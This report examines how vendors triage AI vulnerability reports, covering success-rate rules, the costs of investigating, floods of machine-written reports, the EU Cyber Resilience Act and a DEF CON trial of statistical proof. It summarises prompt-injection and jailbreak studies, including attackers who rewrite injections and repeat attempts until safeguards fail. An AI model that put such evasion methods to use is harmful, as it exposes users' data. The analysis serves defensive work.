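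Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 comes closer to a triager's situation. The company prepared attacks on an older model, then made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 successes came from ten scenarios, where the success rate was 29%. If every attempt had carried the same risk, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. A flaw with a success rate near 29% would usually fail a 50% requirement, even though a triager who made ten attempts would nearly always see at least one success. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity. None worked when it switched on auto mode, a set of safeguards that inspects both what the agent reads and what it is about to do.

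The results of repeated attempts can also be close to independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of a very small open model with 174 prompts, each run twice. The measured rates give an estimated 99.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. After allowing for differences between prompts, the estimate is 93.6% for an attacker who keeps resending the same one. In a much smaller test, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one prompt failed in all five trials when sent once and succeeded in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. Independent attempts with a 6% success rate would produce about the same result, but five trials are too few to tell whether the attempts were independent.

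### Attackers who change the wording

A triager normally pastes in the reporter's exact text, whereas an attacker can rewrite it after every failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares these approaches on 1,024 tasks for browser agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five models.

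Some of this increase comes from making more attempts. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at the original rate of 0.49% would succeed on about 27% of tasks, and on fewer if some tasks were harder than others, so rewriting must account for much of the rise to 65%. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could in principle explain the whole increase, because its original rate was higher and its final rate lower.

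Because attackers learn, their early failures are also a poor guide to later results. In the public competition, successes against three of the models began to accumulate faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found reusable strategies. Gray Swan's automated attacker also improved with training. Its first version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tests, and a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87%. Willison (2026) likewise warns that 6,000 failed attempts against one system don't guarantee that it would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.05%, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate of other attacks.

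Anthropic reasonably cautions that such tests favor the attacker. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each one. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

### Whether to require a minimum rate

A minimum success rate limits the number of attempts needed to check a report. A triager can check a flaw that works half the time in five attempts, but one that works 1% of the time takes about 300, and false reports require the same effort. After a repair, five failures in a row are good evidence that the fix helped if the attack had worked half the time, but engineers need about 300 if it had worked 1% of the time. Partial fixes are even harder to confirm. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% requires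 about 430 attempts on each version. A product team could reasonably refuse to work on a flaw when it has no practical way to tell whether its changes have any effect.

This argument is strongest when the only fix is to retrain the model or reword its instructions. If the vendor instead stops Ines's inbox leak by blocking outside images, an engineer can test the block by giving the program a summary that already contains such an image, without waiting for the model to follow a hidden instruction.

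The main argument against requiring a minimum success rate is that harm also depends on how many people are exposed and how much damage each victim suffers. A flaw that works 60% of the time and reaches 100 people has about 60 victims, while one that works 1% of the time and reaches 100,000 has about 1,000. A vendor that requires a 50% success rate would accept the first report and reject the second. Without the vendor's usage records, the reporter can't easily argue that a low rate still matters.

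Requiring both reliability and serious harm can also make it harder for a reporter to get a real flaw accepted. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 81.43% for GPT-5.5. When the attack had to change something in the application, the rates fell to 7.90% and 28.52%. A harmless demonstration may therefore be more reliable than a harmful one. Suppose Ines's "pineapple" appears in eight of ten summaries and her inbox leak works in two of ten. The first report would fail a harm requirement and the second would fail a 50% rule, although both come from the same weakness.

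## What triage costs vendors and what they gain by downgrading

A triager who runs 300 attempts on one report has less time for the others, so vendors must choose which reports deserve the effort. A simple model of that choice shows when a vendor could honestly wait for an exploit and when waiting would be a mistake.

### When a report is worth investigating

Let p be the chance that a report is valid, L the loss that the vendor avoids by finding a real flaw, and C the cost of investigating. Investigating makes sense when:

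p × L > C

A working exploit raises p. In the first year of its generative AI bounties, Google received just over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. If one in six reports is valid, the starting odds of validity are 1 to 5. An exploit multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often valid reports include an exploit as invalid ones do. A ratio of 10, chosen only for illustration, turns odds of 1 to 5 into 10 to 5, or a probability of about 67%.

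One way to get a ratio of 10 is to suppose that half of valid reports and 5% of invalid ones include an exploit. Out of 240 reports, the vendor would then receive:

| | With an exploit | Without an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20 | 20 |
| Invalid | 10 | 190 |
| Share valid | 67% | 9.5% |

Suppose that an investigation costs $2,000 and that catching a real flaw saves the vendor $15,000. Investigating a report with an exploit then saves $10,000 on average before costs, while investigating one without saves about $1,430, which is less than the investigation costs. The vendor therefore spends less overall by investigating only reports with exploits, even though it misses half of the real flaws.

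Under this model, the vendor should investigate every report, with or without an exploit, if a real flaw would cost it more than $21,000 or if its own engineers can halve the cost of a check. The model therefore justifies asking for an exploit when flaws cost little and checks cost a lot, but not when flaws are more dangerous, as in an agent that can read a user's inbox and send email.

An exploit also changes the other two quantities. It usually lowers C, because the engineer has something to run, and it can raise the vendor's estimate of L by revealing a harm that nobody had considered. Asking the reporter for more evidence also moves part of the work to someone outside the company, who may need much longer to do it.

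Google's figure is only a rough substitute for p, because it counts changes to products, and a product team may accept that a flaw is real without fixing it. Google also noticed that many researchers found problems outside the programme's scope, especially jailbreaks, and such reports can be accurate without leading to a change. The share of true reports was therefore probably higher than one in six. Using the figure to defend low ratings is also somewhat circular. If Google had been underrating reports, it would have made fewer changes, and the low rate would then seem to justify its scepticism.

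The figure suggests that reports about AI vulnerabilities were not unusually poor, because Google's wider reward programme had a similar rate. But Google published the figure in December 2024, before machine-written reports became such a large problem.

### The flood of machine-written reports

The clearest figures on declining report quality come from curl, a widely used open-source data transfer tool. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), more than 15% of the reports to curl's bounty used to describe confirmed vulnerabilities, but by 2025 the share had fallen below 5%. With the same likelihood ratio of 10, a fall from 15% to 5% lowers the chance that a report with an exploit is valid from about 64% to about 34%, so a triager would have good reason to trust the same evidence less. The project later cancelled the bounty.

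Google asked for better evidence before it closed part of its open-source programme. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), the company complained in March that some AI-generated reports invented a way to trigger the bug, while others described bugs with little effect on security. It said it would require "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source code.

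Demanding proof did not solve the problem. On 1 October 2026 Google's open-source bug bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google said "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts some of these reports through its cloud programme and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It isn't clear whether reporters ignored the demand for proof or used AI to produce something that resembled proof.

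In June 2026, Apple instead capped how many new reports each researcher can have open, with a 30-day wait for anyone who reaches the cap. The Italian security startup Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 vulnerabilities in macOS in three weeks, and the cap at first prevented it from reporting some of them. TechSpot describes one of these as a working exploit that started from an old password method in Screen Sharing and ended with full administrator rights. It also mentions a finding worth up to $200,000 on the black market.

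In both accounts of the delay, a serious finding had to wait, but the details differ slightly. TechSpot writes that the quota blocked Bynario from reporting five flaws, whereas IT之家's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Financial Times story, says Apple accepted five and refused the rest. Apple told the Financial Times that researchers can request a higher quota at any time, and it has since contacted Bynario.

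Apple's cap can also block an excellent report, even one with a working exploit, before anyone at Apple has read it, because the cap depends on how many reports the researcher already has open. A cap still has some merit, because a person has to check each report, and checking a report takes much longer than generating one. It also gives researchers a reason to send their best findings first, if they can identify them.

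These examples concern ordinary software rather than chatbots or agents, so they don't show how many reports about AI products are invalid. Some AI-assisted reports are useful. TechSpot notes that two recent versions of Google's Chrome browser together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Vendors have to deal with many more real reports as well as many more false ones.

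Some reporters never find out what happened to their report. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) believes that many projects now discard AI-generated submissions and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling people their reports were invalid. He also rejects the suggestion that AI could sort the queue, because a filter might throw out a real flaw, or might fail to detect that a report is false if the same model wrote it. He offers no measurements, so his argument supports checking filters for mistakes but does not show that they fail.

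### Exploits that assume the attacker has already won

An exploit can work and still prove very little. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the open-source maintainer defnull complains about AI-assisted reports that attribute the consequences of a breach somewhere else to the software. In one report, an attacker could run code on a server by forging a signed cookie, but only after stealing the secret key used to sign cookies. In another, the proof of concept called an internal function directly and so skipped the checks that normally protect it.

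defnull recommends asking for a demonstration of the entire attack under realistic conditions. This is close to requiring a working exploit, and here the requirement is reasonable. But defnull would also accept a realistic example of how the necessary conditions could arise. A reporter could supply that in a paragraph, without stealing anything or building the rest of the attack.

Ines's pineapple email meets this standard because it assumes only that a stranger can email her. But a report that an assistant misbehaves after an attacker has rewritten its system prompt would need to explain how the attacker was able to rewrite it. Disputes about coding agents, such as the one over Cursor's handling of project folders, are often harder to settle.

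A report that assumes an earlier breach may still describe something worth fixing. defnull makes an exception for a real bug that greatly increases the damage from another common bug, though he would usually handle it as an ordinary public issue rather than a security vulnerability. Many injection attacks combine weaknesses in this way, as Rehberger's ChatGPT exploit did, so a triager who assesses each weakness separately could reject both parts of the same attack.

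### When AI can write the exploit

Until recently, building an exploit took skill and time, which discouraged people from sending one with a false report. AI reduces the skill and time needed. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, which describes models that can find exploitable vulnerabilities without human help and at unprecedented speed.

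The value of an exploit as evidence then depends on whether the vendor runs it. Suppose that, with AI, 90% of valid reports include a working exploit and 30% of invalid ones include code that looks convincing. If the vendor only reads the code, the likelihood ratio falls to 3, and with Google's starting odds, a report with such code has only a 38% chance of being valid. But if the vendor runs the code on a clean copy of the product and only 2% of invalid reports pass, the ratio rises to 45 and the chance to 90%. These percentages are invented too, but they show that when exploits become easy to produce, they can become weaker evidence if the vendor only reads them and stronger evidence if it runs them.

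Running the code doesn't catch every bad report. defnull's stolen-key attack would succeed on the clean copy if the tester supplied the key, so someone still has to judge whether the starting conditions are realistic. One failed run also isn't enough to reject an exploit against an AI product.

The demand for an exploit also becomes easier to meet, because a researcher who understands a flaw but can't write the attack code may now get help from a model. Fewer real flaws should then go unreported or unproven for lack of programming skill. If nearly every reporter could get this help, a missing exploit would be much stronger evidence against a report. But vendors might start treating it that way too soon. Some companies restrict their best hacking models to approved users, and ordinary models may refuse to write an attack, so some reporters may still be unable to get this help.

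Tools that make exploits easier to write also make waiting more dangerous, since attackers can use them too. Bachmeyer's message quotes Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat Enterprise Linux and has seen several independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still secret. If several friendly researchers can find a flaw within weeks, an attacker may already have found it. In the model, this risk raises the expected loss from leaving a real flaw open, which favours investigating weaker reports than before.

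Google still pays up to $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit, which takes the attacker through all the browser's layers of defence, while its payments for some individual bugs may fall, according to SecurityWeek. This could be because single bugs have become easy to find but not easy to combine, or equally because a complete chain can do more harm.

### Possible rewards for a low rating

The discussion so far assumes that vendors want an accurate answer at the lowest cost. Some researchers suspect that vendors also prefer to give a low rating or a refusal. Vendors can benefit from either in several ways, but that doesn't prove that these benefits motivate their decisions.

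The most obvious gain from downgrading is a smaller payout. Microsoft pays $4,000 less for a well-prepared prompt injection report if it grades the vulnerability important rather than critical. In Google's *OSS VRP*, which dates from before the pause, a product vulnerability in a flagship project earns $500 to $7,500, while a supply chain compromise earns up to $31,337. Each company's staff decide which grade or category applies, so they can affect how much the company pays.

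Still, reward money probably doesn't matter much to companies of this size. Google paid just over $50,000 for AI reports in the programme's first year, or around $360 per report received. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025, and SecurityWeek reports that it expects to pay more in 2026. The engineers' time taken up by a high rating is probably a bigger burden than the bounty. GitLab, for example, sets the deadline for a fix according to severity. A manager could therefore want a lower rating regardless of the bounty, although none of the published cases shows a manager asking for one.

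Researchers' complaints about unpaid work show how hard it is to establish motives. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects several about Apple. The researchers known as Mysk reported a macOS bug in October 2025, which Apple fixed in March 2026. Apple then told them the report was a duplicate and would earn no reward. Mysk doubts this, since the bug had existed in every earlier version and two independent reports of it would be quite a coincidence. Lang's experience makes such coincidences more believable, at least for flaws that AI tools can find. But if the report was a duplicate, Apple had known about the bug for even longer before fixing it.

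Another researcher in Tsai's collection, Lior Halphon, received his payment and credit only after complaining on Twitter. He still thought the experience "reeked of incompetence and severe lack of organization" rather than malice. Disorganisation would explain many slow and contradictory replies, including some from AI vendors, but an outsider who sees only the correspondence usually can't distinguish it from reluctance.

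There is better evidence that vendors reject flaws they can't completely fix, because some give this as their reason. Google said it left jailbreaks out of its first AI bounty partly because any model might have infinitely many and preventing them all might be infeasible. It also found jailbreaks hard to tell apart, which is awkward for a programme that pays only the first person to report each problem. Most also affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess.

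These are sensible reasons not to offer an open-ended reward. Google didn't deny that jailbreaks do harm, and it planned to give researchers grants to study them. A lower severity rating would be harder to defend on the same grounds, because CVSS doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to fix, and a flaw that can't be fixed is, if anything, more worrying. Outsiders can only infer whether triagers let the difficulty of a fix influence their ratings, because vendors rarely publish the reasoning behind a score.

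A fix can also make a product less useful. An assistant that needs permission to open every link is safer but more annoying, and GitHub's policy openly accepts some risk in exchange for usability. This is often a fair decision, because customers chose the product for what it can do. But a vendor is wrong to treat a risk as minor just because it has decided to accept it. HackerOne's "informative" label doesn't show whether the vendor made this mistake.

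A vendor that declines to call something a vulnerability also avoids a public CVE record. Customers, competitors and journalists can count those records, so vendors may understandably dislike them. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid bounties for reports of the Comment and Control attack but issued no CVEs. Many such omissions have an innocent explanation, because when a vendor fixes a hosted service for everyone at once, customers have nothing to install and little use for a reference number. That explanation is weaker for software that customers run and configure themselves. Vendors don't always avoid public records, though, and Microsoft issued CVEs with high severity scores for several Copilot attacks.

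Vendors can sometimes place responsibility on someone else. Cursor pointed to its customers, and Anthropic to developers who build on its protocol. These responses are on record, but it is only a suspicion that the companies chose them to save work. defnull, who doesn't sell an AI product, makes a similar argument about his own field. He says that software that expects trusted input can't be blamed for what happens when a developer feeds it hostile text, and that maintainers can't fix bugs in other people's programs. That argument is convincing only if the other party knows about the risk and can do something about it.

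Finally, the customer may suffer most of the harm. The earlier report without an exploit had a 9.5% chance of being valid. If a real flaw costs the vendor $15,000 and its customers another $60,000, investigating is worth about $7,140 to everyone together but only $1,430 to the vendor. If the investigation costs $2,000, the vendor would skip it even though it is worthwhile overall. This can happen without anyone lying, because the triager may never see the harm a stolen inbox does to its owner.

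The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes a similar point about the software market in general, stating in its opening that widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent security updates impose costs on users and society. This supports the economic argument but isn't evidence about any particular rating. CVSS also partly counteracts the problem, because it scores the loss of confidentiality regardless of whose data it was.

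### Pressure from publication and customers

A researcher can publish a report that the vendor doesn't act on. Mysk says that Apple dismissed its report about apps reading the clipboard, but added a notification to iOS after Mysk published a demonstration and the press covered it. This is Mysk's account alone, and Apple may have had other reasons. Cursor reportedly fixed a flaw one day before Mindgard published its findings, and that fix may also have been prompted by the prospect of publication.

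*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), a larger study, supports the idea that publicity speeds up repairs. It combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure multiplied the instantaneous probability of a patch by nearly two and a half. For example, if undisclosed flaws each had a steady 1% chance of being patched each day, half would be patched after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would be patched after about 28 days.

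Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities that were more severe or that CERT/CC had disclosed. An unfairly low rating is therefore likely to delay the repair as well as reduce the reward. The CERT/CC result suggests that who publishes a vulnerability matters, though CERT/CC may also have handled flaws that vendors would have taken more seriously anyway.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes data from the study, covering vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003, and gives a less certain picture. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The post suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches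 for private reports took 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model.

That conclusion is doubtful. In this kind of model, a positive effect normally means that a patch comes sooner, and the 35% comes from a positive effect for private reports. Unless the labels for private and public reports are reversed in the data, the result would contradict Arora and colleagues. Both versions of the model also explain little of the variation in patching times. The original study remains the better evidence, but it covers software from more than twenty years ago, which vendors fixed by sending out patches. It can't show how much publicity speeds up changes to a hosted assistant or a language model.

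Attackers also read published reports, so researchers usually give the vendor a deadline before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* describes a trial in which the team also announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. This puts some pressure on the vendor without giving attackers an exploit. The pressure depends on Project Zero's reputation, so an unknown researcher making the same announcement might get no reaction.

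Bachmeyer goes further and argues that a flaw found with a public AI model should be treated as already known, so that maintainers can work on it in the open instead of spending time keeping it secret. The AI services company he was arguing with answered that private reports let projects work at their own pace, while public ones help attackers. Bachmeyer's position makes most sense for flaws that are quick to fix. For a prompt injection with no complete fix, early publication could leave users exposed for a long time.

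Customers can pressure vendors without publishing anything. One company stopped using Cursor while it waited for proof of a fix, and a pause like that could cost a vendor far more than a bounty. But customers can only react to flaws they hear about, so this pressure is weakest when vendors pay researchers and don't warn customers.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act gives vendors a legal reason to pay attention to some vulnerabilities. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

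A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines: a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. The notices go to ENISA and a national response team, not straight to the public. The national team shares them with its counterparts in other countries, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances.

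A working exploit does not by itself trigger the duty to report. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. If Ines leaks an invented login code from one of her own accounts to another, she is not malicious and the owner has agreed. The vendor could have her complete exploit, reproduce it every time and still have nothing to report under this rule. The legal standard is deliberately higher than anything the bounty programmes ask for, because its purpose is to warn authorities about attacks in progress. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares it with the American idea of "known exploited vulnerabilities".

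The duty doesn't depend on the vendor's severity rating either. A company that rated an injection as low severity would still have to report it once it knew that criminals were using it. This gives vendors a reason not to dismiss a flaw too casually, because they might later have to file an embarrassing report. But the rule could also discourage them from looking for attacks, since the reporting deadline runs only from when they learn of one. And a vendor that considers a behaviour intended might argue that there is no vulnerability to report. These possible effects of the wording are undocumented, and the duty is too new for anyone to know which will matter.

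The Act also covers AI products unevenly. It includes a manufacturer's remote data processing if one of the product's functions depends on it, so the servers behind an installed coding assistant probably count. Standalone cloud services fall under a different EU law, the NIS2 Directive. The Act may therefore not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, even though it covers the same company's desktop app connected to the same model.

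Later legislation has not removed the reporting duty. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records an amendment to the EU's AI Act that links that act's cybersecurity requirement to the Cyber Resilience Act from 2 August 2026. A separate proposal would create a single place to report incidents under several EU laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws the proposal would affect. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a set of member states' comments updated in March, shows that Germany had not finished reviewing the proposal.

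## What reporters and recipients say, and a trial of statistical proof

A vendor can make reports cheaper to check by collecting the right facts when a researcher submits one. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues asked 49 experts from 32 organisations what a good form should contain. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and 14 were academics, but only three came from bounty platforms. The team also compared the forms of 12 reporting systems with FLARE-AI, a form of its own:

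| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

MITRE ATLAS collects reports of attacks on AI systems from any vendor. The number of fields in a report form is only a rough guide to how much a recipient learns. The AI Incident Database, a public register, has 19 fields that cover nine kinds of information, while OpenAI's seven fields cover more than nine.

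### Short forms and detailed reports

Security researchers warned the team that a long list of compulsory questions would discourage reporting, but recipients wanted more detail. Developers wanted to know the exact model version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's country, since local law may impose duties on them. Recipients also wanted to know whether the flaw was already public, which only CERT/CC and Google ask. Several developers wanted a way to identify the chat session. If a flaw works only one time in a hundred, the vendor might then be able to find the successful attempt in its logs instead of recreating it.

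FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last one stops the report and refers the person to specialised authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The consultation led to several changes in wording and layout. Reporters can now answer "unknown" if they can't tell which model they were using, and they rate severity separately for individuals and for society, since slightly misleading answers may hardly affect one user but matter a good deal across millions of users. A reporter can send the finished report to several developers and databases at once.

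Some security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports on real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the parts that confused them. Nobody has yet compared it with existing forms on how many reports arrive or how quickly vendors deal with them. Longpre and colleagues leave that comparison to later research, so it isn't known whether a vendor would rate the same flaw differently if it were reported through the new form.

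A small experiment suggests that a report's layout can affect its severity rating, though the raters were language models. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) used a report about a program that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 read the original report, reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.1. The reporter had never claimed a takeover. The researchers then had a model rewrite the report under fixed headings that separated what the demonstration showed from what the reporter said might follow. Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 4.2 when it read this version.

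The experiment covered only four reports, but the tidier report received the lower score because it did less to prompt the model to consider what could happen next. The same could happen to Ines's "pineapple" if a form recorded the altered summary and nobody considered what else a stranger's email could make the assistant do.

### Disputes as hunters and recipients describe them

The most detailed survey of bug hunters predates ChatGPT and covers ordinary software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list the benefits and difficulties of the work. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24 people.

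Slow or missing replies ranked as the biggest difficulty. Next came dissatisfaction with the response, such as a downgraded severity or a smaller reward than expected, and then unclear scope, which only three of the original 56 had thought to list. The researchers gave each factor a worth, π, such that the chance of a hunter placing factor j above factor k is:

π(j) / [π(j) + π(k)]

Slow replies have a worth of 0.130, dissatisfaction with the response 0.120 and unclear scope 0.082. A hunter would therefore rank slow replies above dissatisfaction with the response 52% of the time, nearly a tie, and above unclear scope 61% of the time.

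Of the 24 interviewees, 16 recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation, usually over whether the bug counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight thought staff had misunderstood reports, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. Nine also blamed hunters for some of the trouble, mostly because reports can be unclear. Among interviewees who had turned to a platform for mediation or had a view on it, eight were negative and five positive. Two said they might not report a potential bug if they expected an argument about scope. Even complete records of a vendor's decisions would leave out bugs withheld for this reason.

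Scope is probably a bigger problem for people who test AI products, since many of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied do not mention AI in their policies. There seems to be no comparable survey of these testers. The bounty platform YesWeHack (2026) surveyed hunters about AI, but its AI questions were about the tools they use to find bugs.

One outside critic has tried to judge OpenAI's safety bounty from its public page. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports six rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payout over the latest three months of $250, the programme's minimum. The critic thinks OpenAI's systems are probably already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be keeping payouts down. Since OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected, the six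 awards fit all three explanations. The post also notes that OpenAI accepts high-impact attacks that fall short of its 50% success requirement if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

Recipients have their own complaints. Open-source maintainers in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (2024) ranked overstated severity fourth among the difficulties of reviewing bounty reports, though six of those interviewed thought hunters' severity ratings were right or close enough. The security company Sophos treats arguments over reproducibility, severity and scope as normal in its own bounty program, and cites them as one reason for using an outside platform (*Bug bounties in the Mythos era*). Its share of valid reports has always been fairly low, and AI has made the problem much worse.

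Bug hunters and recipients can both be right, because hunters remember the good findings that companies marked down, while maintainers remember the "critical" bugs that turned out to be trivial.

### The DEF CON trial

In August 2024, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried a different standard of proof. Participants had to show that a language model did not behave as documented, but did not need to harm anyone or steal anything. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, mostly from the judges' perspective.

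The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a new model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. OLMo was supposed to handle all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard was supposed to stop the harmful ones.

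Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged each report on three points:

- significance: whether the problem matters
- evidence: whether the data support the claim
- consistency: whether the behaviour violates the documentation

The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

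The second point was the hardest for people used to finding security bugs. Suppose a model card states that the filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and a participant gets one through. That is consistent with the card. Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, someone who tries 40 harmful requests has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the filter. But if the participant picks one kind of request, such as requests phrased as fiction, tries 40 examples and gets eight through, the result is very hard to explain by luck. At a true failure rate of 5%, eight or more would get through in about one in 1,400 such tests.

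This reasoning fails if the participant tried 400 requests and submitted the most favourable 40. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

Most participants began with single prompts that produced something harmful. The judges sent most reports back at the first check as not significant enough, most often because they gave another example of a known weakness. The rejections discouraged participants, so during the first day the panel introduced two levels of reward: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day.

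One participant, whom the organisers call "the security engineer", was annoyed when the judges turned down his single prompts. He then earned some awards of $50, and was annoyed again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several conversations with the panel, he put together broader evidence that won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid to participants. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small awards.

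Few others can have met the higher standard. If the panel paid only the two fixed amounts and that one bonus, it gave at most 12 awards of $500 across 200 reports. People who couldn't meet that standard may still have found real flaws, because collecting enough examples takes time and the event lasted two days.

A second participant, a policy researcher, ignored the filter and read the model card closely. Its broad claims could be taken to mean that OLMo was suitable for giving legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to exclude that use, which was already ruled out by a policy that participants had not seen.

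### The judges' difficulties

The panel treated each report as a small scientific paper, which took far more work than checking whether an exploit runs. There was no tool for marking individual answers as safe or unsafe, so participants had to describe their judgements in the report. The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful when that depended on the user's purpose or on local law. Some reports called for knowledge of chemistry or law, and the organisers were lucky to have suitable experts nearby.

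While reviewing the reports, the judges also discovered that they had not set up the system as they thought. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. A fixed refusal would have been more reliable. Some participants had been reporting the effects of a setting they could not see.

The immediate result was a revised model card. McGregor and colleagues also expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they did not measure whether the models improved. Revising the documentation can protect people who read it, but it also lets a vendor remove a flaw of this kind just by promising less. If the maker of Ines's assistant wrote that summaries may follow instructions found in emails, her report would no longer show a departure from the documentation, even though the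 assistant would be no safer.

The trial shows that outsiders can prove a pattern of failure without a dramatic exploit, at least when judges are there to explain what they want. It's less clear how well this would work for a company that receives thousands of reports and has no help desk. Statistical proof suits claims that allow for some failures, such as a filter's success rate, but a single leak disproves a vendor's promise that no stranger can read a user's inbox.

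### Whether anyone has measured triage errors

Complaints can't show how often triagers make mistakes. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, eight of whom had found at least 100 bugs, so a single disputed decision might be one among a hundred, and the vendor may have been right about it. To measure the error rate, independent experts would have to re-rate a random sample of triage decisions, and nobody appears to have published such a study. Feng and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no benchmark records even how much independent assessors disagree about the same bounty report.

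The nearest substitute compares similar reports that received different decisions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne and used software to find 259 pairs that described much the same kind of problem but received different labels. The reporter with the higher reputation score got the better result in 155 pairs, the other reporter did in 66, and the two had equal scores in 38. Excluding the ties, the higher-scoring reporter got the better result 70% of the time.

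This could be favouritism, or experienced hunters may be better at choosing where to look. In one of the study's examples, two people reported that an attacker could hide a website inside another page and trick visitors into clicking on it. Their demonstrations were almost identical, but only the report from the person with the higher reputation (8,342 against 44) was accepted. That report concerned a web application, while the other concerned the Kubernetes project's website, where the reviewer said a click could not change anything sensitive. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system to reduce the judges' workload, but if reputation does sway reviewers, such a system would make it harder for newcomers to get a fair reading.

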